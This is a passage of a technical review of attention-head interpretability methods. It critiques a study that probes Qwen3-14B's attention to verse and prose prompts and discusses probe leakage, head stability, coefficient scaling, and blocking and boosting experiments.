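Leakage occurs when the data used to test a result influences the choices behind it. A separate calibration set prevents the most obvious kind. If the researchers had tried many layer groupings on the main dataset and kept the one with the most accurate probe, some of that accuracy would have been luck. For example, suppose 20 groupings all have a true accuracy of 66%, and their measured accuracies vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The highest measured accuracy will be about 70% on average.

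Using the same 20 pairs to choose the layer groups and the labels is less of a problem, because the layer clustering doesn't use the token labels. Both choices still reflect anything unusual about those 20 requests.

The token categories were based partly on the main dataset. Before the attention analysis, Sorokoletova and colleagues added and removed poetic devices such as rhyme and metaphor in 30 of its prose-verse pairs to see whether the safety of the responses changed. They then designed the six categories to capture the factors they had observed, and tested features based on them on a dataset that included the same 30 pairs. This overlap probably had little effect on the results, because the pairs make up only 2.5% of the prompts and the researchers didn't choose the categories by probe accuracy. Leaving the pairs out of the probe's data would show whether it did.

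The two datasets could also be related in style. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, wrote the verse in the main dataset by following a few example poems. If any of those examples were also calibration prompts, the main dataset would contain many imitations of them, and repeating the layer clustering on it would be a weaker test than the dataset's size suggests. Verse by human poets on unrelated subjects would be a better test.

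### Head roles on new data

Several recent studies have checked whether attention heads keep their roles when the text changes. The results depend on the role and on how researchers identify the heads.

*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) ranks the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, by how they attend to images. It reports that the top 100 heads for comics and the top 100 for photographs have 85 in common. In a model with around 1,000 heads, two random sets of 100 would share only about 10. The single top head was also the same, but the overlap was as low as 33% among the top three to eight heads. A researcher who studied only a handful of heads could easily overestimate how much the top heads depend on the dataset.

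The study also compared the 15 heads unique to each dataset with 20 random sets of 15 heads from the same layers. The unique heads were no better than the random ones on the study's measure of the heads' effect. The unique heads may have been close to the cutoff in both rankings, so that small fluctuations determined which list they entered.

Some attention heads keep their roles across datasets better than others. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) studied how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. It found that the heads that recognise the kind of task were largely the same across datasets, as were induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. The heads involved in learning the task from the examples varied substantially. In three Llama models, disabling the top 3% of task-recognition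 heads identified on film reviews reduced accuracy on three other datasets to near zero. The effect was weaker in two Qwen models.

A study's scoring method can make attention heads look more specialised than they are. *CASS* (2026), a study of model merging, selects the 20% of heads whose contribution to each task most exceeds their own average across all tasks. It finds little overlap between many pairs of tasks and moderate overlap between coding and mathematics. But subtracting the average makes low overlap more likely, because a head that is equally important for every task scores zero on all of them.

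Different methods can also pick different heads for the same supposed role. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) compares three ways of finding retrieval heads, which locate relevant information in a long text. In Llama-3.1 8B, three of the top eight heads from the paper's own method were also in one alternative's top eight, and none were in the other's. Reports that call a head a "retrieval head" therefore need to name the method used to find it.

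Mu and colleagues conclude that similarity in attention between layers doesn't depend on the input, but in their comparison it was greater for everyday questions than for mathematics problems. The mathematics prompts were much longer because each included eight worked examples, so length could explain part of the difference.

### Repeating the training

A pattern that holds for all kinds of text may still be specific to one trained model, because training starts from random weights. The same architecture trained on the same data can end up with different heads.

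Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how closely attention heads match across copies of the same model design. They trained models of 26 designs, with 50 copies of each small design and five of each 12-layer one. They compared every head in one copy with all heads in the same layer of another, using the average cosine similarity of their attention maps over 100 prompts. A head's stability was its similarity to its best match in each other copy, averaged over those copies.

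In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average stability of the heads was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were also the least stable in the 12-layer models, and longer prompts lowered stability further. Switching the training method from Adam to AdamW, which limits weight growth more effectively, made the heads more stable in deeper models and barely changed how well the models predicted text.

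Low stability in the middle layers may partly reflect how the heads were matched. Bali and colleagues found that middle-layer heads resemble their neighbours less than heads in early and late layers do. If all the heads in a layer are alike, each will have a close match in another copy of the model, even without a true counterpart there. They also found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads, but they measured it with a different statistic, so the two values aren't directly comparable.

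Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked a simpler role, attending to the preceding token, through the training of nine copies of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. In all four sizes, heads with this role emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their locations varied more than their timing. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others.

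The development of these heads correlated at 0.99 on average between copies of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly, so the similar timing is more informative than the high correlations. Trott selected the heads by their attention alone and didn't test what they contribute to the model's predictions.

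These results suggest comparing heads across models by what they do instead of by their number or exact layer. The adjusted Rand index can't compare layer groups between models with different numbers of layers, because it requires the same items in both groupings. A researcher can instead express each boundary as a fraction of the model's depth. In Qwen3-14B, the large group begins after 7 of 40 layers, or 17.5% of the way through. A boundary at the same fraction in models of different depths would be evidence for a general stage of processing, while one that always came after seven layers would suggest something specific to the early layers.

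## Testing what the groups say about the model

A feature can have a clear name and help predict a result without playing any part in how the model produces that result. In the verse study, attention to punctuation is a clearly named feature that helps distinguish verse from prose, but this doesn't show that Qwen3-14B uses punctuation to tell them apart. To find out, a researcher has to change the attention and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

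### What a feature's name covers

All 72 features in the verse study have readable names because the researchers built them from named parts. A name like "attention to punctuation in layers 5 and 6 during the first phase" describes how to calculate the number, but doesn't explain why it is high. The model may be using the punctuation, one of the full stops may be an attention sink, or the prompt may be short, which raises the average for every category.

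The name doesn't identify a head either, because a high value can come from several heads that each attend to one punctuation mark for unrelated reasons.

### How scale affects a coefficient

Sorokoletova and colleagues judged which features mattered most by plotting the 72 coefficients of a logistic regression that predicts verse or prose. Punctuation has by far the largest coefficients, followed by function words. Early in the response, attention to neutral text in layers 5 and 6 points to prose, while attention to figurative language in those layers points to verse.

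The plotted coefficients come from a second model, which the researchers trained on the unscaled features with an L2 penalty and C fixed at 1. The main probe used an L1 penalty and rescaled features. The researchers describe the second model's coefficients as directly comparable, and in one sense they are. Every feature is an average attention weight, so a coefficient of 20 always means that an increase of 0.01 in the feature adds 0.2 to the total from which the model calculates its probability.

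But some features vary much more than others. Suppose one has a coefficient of −30 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and another has a coefficient of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A difference of one standard deviation changes the total by 0.3 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the second has more influence on the predictions even though its coefficient is smaller in magnitude.

The penalty distorts the comparison further. A feature that varies little needs a large coefficient to have any effect, and the L2 penalty grows with the square of the coefficient. With N responses and C = 1, the penalty leaves roughly this share of the coefficient that a feature would otherwise have:

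share = (Ns²/4) / (Ns²/4 + 1)

where s is the feature's standard deviation. Take three uncorrelated features that are equally informative, so that without a penalty each would change the total by 1 per standard deviation. With the 2,397 responses of the main dataset, they would end up with approximately these coefficients:

| Standard deviation | Coefficient without penalty | Coefficient with penalty | Effect per standard deviation, with penalty |
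|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 8.6 | 0.86 |
| 0.04 | 25 | 12.2 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 5.7 | 0.06 |

The ranking of the penalised coefficients does not measure how informative the features are. Punctuation could rank first partly because attention to it varies more than attention to other categories, which is likely if some punctuation marks are attention sinks. Plotting the coefficients of the original probe, which uses rescaled features, would show whether punctuation still ranks first.

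### How correlated features share a coefficient

Many of the 72 features are correlated, and the L2 penalty affects how the model divides weight among them. Suppose two features are identical and their coefficients must sum to 6. The penalty is 18 if one feature gets all 6 but only 9 if each gets 3, so the model splits the total evenly. With six identical features, each would get a coefficient of 1. A pattern that appears in many features can therefore look unimportant in every one of them.

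When two features are correlated, small chance variations in the data can decide which one a probe with an L1 penalty keeps. Two probes could therefore rely on the same attention pattern but keep different features from the same correlated group. This weakens another of the study's conclusions. Sorokoletova and colleagues compared the non-zero coefficients of their probes and inferred that the attention patterns that distinguish the formats are largely separate from those that predict safety.

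Correlated features can also have coefficients that make sense only together. If the coefficients are +20 for figurative language and −20 for neutral text, the model calculates 20 times the difference between the two features. A researcher who read only the negative coefficient might conclude that attention to neutral text is a sign of prose, although the model uses it only as a baseline for figurative language.

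The probes for safe and unsafe responses are harder still to interpret. Attention to the harmful request has the largest coefficients in both prose and verse, but four of the six categories change direction between the two formats. For example, attention to figurative language is associated with safe responses in verse and unsafe ones in prose. The model may process the two formats differently, but correlations among the features could produce the same reversals, because each balanced prose sample contained only 244 responses for 72 features.

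The error bars in the plots show how much each coefficient varied across the five folds. Any two of the training sets share three quarters of their data, so the bars understate how much the coefficients would vary with new prompts.

Testing each category as a block is safer. A researcher can retrain the probe without the 12 punctuation features. If accuracy barely falls, the other features contain the same information. The researcher can also train the probe on those 12 features alone, and high accuracy would show that punctuation is enough to predict the format.

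### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the words with the highest attention weights are responsible for a model's answer. They studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word and then apply a single attention layer to the results. They argued that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

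Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with gradients and with the change in the output when they removed one word at a time. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. On film reviews, attention in a recurrent network had a τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with word removal. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, τ with gradients was about 0.65. They suspect that the recurrent network mixes information from all the words before attention is applied. The same concern applies to transformers, since a comma's vector in layer 20 can contain information from all the text before it.

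For the second test, they changed the weights and left the rest of the network alone. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave nearly the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights for this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006. The diabetes task was an exception. When the network predicted from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words were strong evidence.

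Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text. A film review averages 179 tokens and the model predicts only one number, so many combinations of weights will give the same answer. Finding another possible explanation doesn't show that the original one is wrong.

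They also checked whether the networks needed attention at all. On a news classification task, forcing the weights to be equal lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so other weights unsurprisingly work there too. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention. These models exist, but their weights differed less from the originals than those that Jain and Wallace had found. To test whether the weights were useful elsewhere, they fixed them in a simple network that processes each word separately. It had these F1 scores:

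| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film opinions | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights performed best, or nearly so, on all four tasks, so they contain information about which words matter. The alternative weights did much worse on three of the tasks.

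Jain and Wallace show that attention weights don't identify a unique explanation, and Wiegreffe and Pinter show that the weights are not arbitrary. These findings are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest, but neither shows what a particular head does in Qwen3-14B. The models in those papers had one attention layer, while Qwen3-14B has 1,600 heads in 40 layers. If a researcher changes the weights of one head, the same information can still reach the output through many others.

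### Weighting attention by the value vectors

Attention weights leave out the size of the value vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, include it by measuring a token's contribution to a head's output as

contribution = ‖α f(x)‖

where α is the attention weight, f(x) is the token's value vector after the head's output projection, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Here is an invented example with two tokens:

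| Token | Weight | f(x) | Length of f(x) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 1.0 |

Token A has four times the weight of token B, but token B contributes 2.5 times as much.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT-base, using the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had collected. Separators, commas and full stops had large attention weights but generally contributed little. For separators, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69, so heads tended to give them more weight when f(x) was shorter. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Common words also had shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank, with 1 for the most common, correlated at 0.75 with the length of f(x) but only 0.06 with the attention weight.

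Punctuation and function words are among the most common tokens in English, and they have the largest coefficients of any categories in the verse study. If Qwen3-14B resembles BERT, attention weights exaggerate how much these tokens contribute to the model's computation. This needs checking in Qwen3-14B itself, which takes little computation because the prompt's value vectors don't change during generation. The researcher multiplies the recorded weights by the lengths of these vectors before combining the heads. A 175-token prompt has 280,000 lengths, one for each token in each of the 1,600 heads.

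Length does not account for direction, however. Two tokens that contribute (1, 0) and (−1, 0) each have length 1, but they cancel out in the head's output. Although the measure shows more accurately what a head moves, it does not show what the model does with it, and later layers may not use even a large contribution.

### Evidence from recent language models

Recent studies have found clear cases where a model's behaviour differed without a matching difference in its attention. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a model was told not to use a particular word and sometimes used it anyway. Where most of the failures occurred, the word's mention in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention in failures and 0.012 in successes, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both. These are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide differences that cancel out.

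*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) measured attention to five kinds of intervention in 36 matched cases. Only one kind affected the behaviour under study, and it was not the one that received the most attention. More surprising wording received more attention. The sample is small and the attention data come from a single layer, but the result is a reason not to treat high attention as a sign of influence.

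Other results are more favourable to attention. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for tokens that consistently receive strong attention across layers. For each token, they take the largest weight it receives from any head in each layer, multiply that weight by 0.8 and add 0.2, then multiply the results from all layers together. With three layers, a token with a maximum weight of 0.7 in each scores 0.44, while one with maximum weights of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.1 scores 0.28, although both average 0.7.

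They tested this on Llama 3.1-8B with 350 questions whose answers appear in an accompanying passage. One measure was how highly each method ranked the answer's tokens in the passage. The other was a test of influence, in which they hid tokens from the model's attention in order of their scores. If the scores are right, hiding the highest-ranked tokens first should change the response much more than hiding the lowest-ranked ones first:

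| Method | Ranking of the answer's tokens | Difference when hiding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention consistency | 0.601 | 0.315 |
| AttnLRP, which traces relevance back from the output | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| AtMan, which alters attention and measures the effect | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| Attention rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| Random scores | 0.113 | −0.006 |

Attention consistency and AttnLRP did about equally well at finding influential tokens, while rollout did poorly with the same attention weights, so how researchers combine the weights matters a great deal. Replacing the maximum over heads with the mean lowered the ranking score from 0.601 to 0.570, which somewhat supports the verse study's use of the maximum. But finding an answer in a passage is a different task from comparing whole responses. The ranking score also uses the best generation step for each question, which a researcher could not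 identify without knowing the answer.

### Tracing why a head attends to a token

Attention weights don't show why a head attends to a token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) approach this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by breaking down the calculation behind the weights. They use "feature" to mean a pattern inside the model that tends to stand for something recognisable, such as the end of a line, rather than an entry in a table.

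If the attending token's vector is a sum of features a₁, a₂ and so on, and the attended token's vector is a sum of features b₁, b₂ and so on, the score between the two tokens is also a sum, with one term for every pair:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢW_Q)(bⱼW_K)ᵀ / √d

Here W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce the head's queries and keys. Suppose a head gives a line break a score of 5, and 4 points of that come from a pair of features, one for "start of a poem's continuation" at the attending token and the other for "end of a line of verse" at the line break. The researcher can then test whether this pair explains the attention. If most of the score instead comes from features that every sink shares, the line break's role in the poem is probably irrelevant.

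Kamath and colleagues add these interactions to attribution graphs, which show how features affect one another and the output. Earlier attribution graphs treated the attention weights as given, so they could show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) offers an interactive tool for checking the names that researchers give to heads. It displays a head's behaviour over the full range of texts instead of a few chosen examples.

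### Blocking attention to one category

An experiment can test whether a model uses a pattern. Suppose a researcher believes that early attention to punctuation in layers 5 and 6 helps Qwen3-14B to recognise verse. The researcher could ask the model to continue harmless poems in the same form, then measure the probability that it gives to a line break wherever its normal continuation has one. The test would go as follows:

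1. Run the model normally and save each continuation.
2. Run it again on the same tokens. In layers 5 and 6, during steps 0–16, set the scores for the prompt's punctuation to minus infinity before the softmax.
3. Measure how far the probability of the line breaks falls.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, blocking randomly chosen prompt tokens from other categories instead.
5. Block the punctuation in two other layers, and in a later phase.

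Using the saved tokens in both runs keeps the comparison fair. If the model generated new text while its attention was blocked, one different token could change everything after it, and the researcher would be comparing two different texts.

The random tokens should match the punctuation in number, approximate position and total attention. If the punctuation receives 0.30 of a head's attention, blocking it makes every other weight 1 / 0.70 = 1.43 times as large. Blocking random tokens that receive 0.05 makes the other weights 1.05 times as large, so a bigger effect from blocking the punctuation could be due to the larger rescaling. An attention sink may have no counterpart that receives similar attention, so it is best blocked separately.

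The researcher should first average each set's effect over many poems, because the poems are the independent observations. With 99 random sets, the researcher then counts those whose average effect is at least as large as the punctuation's. If there are two, the p-value is (2 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.03.

This test is narrower than removing whole heads, as Katzy and colleagues did, because the heads can still attend to everything else. It can also miss indirect routes, since words after a comma may copy information from the comma while the model processes the prompt, and a generated token can then get that information from those words. *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026) distinguishes lazy blocking, which stops only the current token from attending to a category, from total blocking, which also stops the tokens in between. The verse study's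 features measure direct attention from generated tokens, so lazy blocking tests what those features measure. Total blocking tests whether the model needs information from the punctuation by any route through those layers.

### Boosting attention

Boosting is the opposite test. The researcher multiplies the attention weights on a category by a factor β and then divides the whole row by its new total, so that it sums to 1 again. If the category originally has a share p of the attention, its new share is

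p′ = βp / (1 − p + βp)

A category's 10% share of the attention rises to 18% with β = 2, 36% with β = 5 and 85% with β = 50. If attention to punctuation helps the model recognise verse, moderate boosts should strengthen that behaviour and larger boosts should strengthen it further, at least up to a point. As with blocking, the controls are matched random tokens, which receive the same increase in attention.

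### Experiments on multimodal models

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues published blocking and boosting experiments on multimodal models, which take images as well as text. They tested two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision and two of Qwen2.5-VL. In the main task, each model received a photograph of one of 11 kinds of fruit, along with an unrelated math problem. It had to name the fruit in one sentence and then answer the problem in another.

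Attention to the image peaked when the models named the fruit, and attention to the problem peaked when they answered it. When the researchers reversed the order of the tasks, the peaks changed places. They then blocked attention to the image in all layers and heads, either at the fruit's name or during the opening words "The fruit in the image is". The table shows how often each model named the fruit correctly:

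| Blocking of the image | LLaVA 0.5B | LLaVA 7B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 65.3% |
| Lazy, at the fruit's name | 6.4% | 33.4% | 36.1% | 46.7% |
| Total, at the fruit's name | 31.1% | 15.0% | 37.3% | 28.5% |
| Total, during the opening words | 69.1% | 70.9% | 65.5% | 69.5% |

The last row serves as an effective control because it blocks the same image tokens for several steps instead of one and does no harm. The drop at the fruit's name therefore occurs because the models need the image at that moment, not simply because so many tokens were removed from their attention.

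Gupta and colleagues also blocked other parts of the input in two of the models. They recorded how often the model named the fruit correctly and how often it gave any answer to the mathematics problem:

| Blocked tokens | Steps | Fruit correct, LLaVA 7B | Fruit correct, Qwen 3B | Problem answered, LLaVA 7B | Problem answered, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.9% | 64.8% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
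| First token | All | 71.1% | 67.0% | 100% | 91.3% |
| Instruction | Between the two sentences | 70.7% | 66.3% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Model's earlier output | All | 16.3% | 47.4% | 2.7% | 0.7% |

The first token received about 30% of LLaVA 7B's attention in one example, yet blocking attention to it did no harm. Blocking attention to the instruction for a single step between the sentences almost always stopped the models from going on to the second task. The size of an attention weight would not have predicted this difference. The experiment provides little evidence about how the models solve the problems, because they solved only about 4% even without blocking.

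The controls vary the timing and include a token with no useful content. Blocking a matched set of random tokens would strengthen the result for the instruction, since blocking any similar number of tokens between the two sentences might also end the response. Gupta and colleagues also intervened in all layers at once, so the experiments don't show which layers the models need. They found that attention to the image and text rose and fell at similar times in early, middle and late layers, with the sharpest peaks mostly in the late ones.

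For the boosting test, the models saw an image with a caption that described the position of an object wrongly. They had to state both the position in the image and the one in the caption. The researchers boosted attention to the image as the model began to describe the position in the image, and to the caption as it began to describe the one in the caption. As a comparison, they boosted the image throughout the response. The models got both positions right this often:

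| Boosting | LLaVA 7B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 28.5% | 50.7% |
| Image, throughout | 8.6% | 16.5% | 16.1% |
| Image or caption, at the matching step | 49.8% | 37.1% | 53.4% |

LLaVA 7B, the model that had attended mainly to the caption when describing the image, gained the most, so the boost seems to have corrected a real weakness. But the comparison changes both the timing and the total amount of boosting. Boosting the caption at the image step and the image at the caption step would show more clearly whether the boost needs to match the step. The researchers chose the boost factors by trying a range of values, but accuracy changed by no more than about one percentage point over much of that range, so the choice explains little of LLaVA's gain.

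### Interpreting null and positive results

If blocking punctuation in layers 5 and 6 has no more effect than blocking random tokens, the model probably doesn't need that direct attention for the behaviour tested. The information may still reach the output through later layers or through words that have already copied it. The experiment may also be too small to detect an effect, so the researcher should report a confidence interval. If a drop of up to ten percentage points is still plausible, the null result excludes very little. Including an intervention known to work, such as blocking the whole prompt, also helps confirm that the outcome can change.

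A null result is compatible with an accurate probe, because attention to punctuation could be a by-product of how the model processes verse. It would then predict the format well without affecting anything.

A positive result shows that the attention affects the behaviour, but the researcher's explanation may still be wrong. The model might use line breaks to recognise verse, to count lines or to find where the last sentence ended. A second experiment could distinguish between these explanations by replacing the line breaks with another mark that divides the lines just as clearly.

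A positive result also doesn't show that attention explains the differences between normal responses. Blocking the image made the models name the wrong fruit, but they also did so about 35% of the time without blocking. Those errors may have come from poor recognition of the image rather than too little attention to it. To attribute such differences to attention, a researcher has to show that changes in attention as small as those that occur naturally affect the response.

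### Keeping the model within its normal range

During training, the later layers learn to process the kinds of vectors that normal attention produces. An intervention can produce vectors unlike any of these, and the model may then fail for reasons unrelated to the blocked information. When its earlier output was blocked, LLaVA 7B got stuck in loops such as "The fruit in the fruit in the fruit". When the image was blocked, the smallest LLaVA listed words from the mathematics problems, such as "money" and "cats", as fruits. Qwen 7B often responded that there was no image, and sometimes continued to do so after the one blocked step.

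Some of these responses are informative. Denying that there is an image makes sense if the model can't access the image. Endless repetition is harder to interpret because many kinds of damage could cause it.

Boosting can be just as extreme. Gupta and colleagues report that the boosted category in LLaVA 7B averaged 7.56% of the attention. They used β = 50, which raises its share to about 80% by the formula above. In Qwen 7B, β = 200 raises the share from an average of 7.18% to about 94%. The models' accuracy improved, so these changes were not destructive, but they show what attention can do under unusual conditions rather than how much it matters under ordinary ones.

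A researcher can keep the change within the normal range by setting the category's share of attention to a value it has in other prompts. Suppose punctuation receives 20% of a head's attention in a poem and typically 12% in prose of the same length. Setting β = 0.545 lowers its share in the poem from 20% to 12%. If this change alone made the model less likely to continue in verse, while the same reduction for matched random tokens did not, the result would be much better evidence than the result of blocking attention to punctuation completely.

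The researcher should also compare the length of each altered head's output with its usual range. If most altered outputs are longer or shorter than almost all the normal ones, they should use a smaller change before drawing any conclusion about punctuation.
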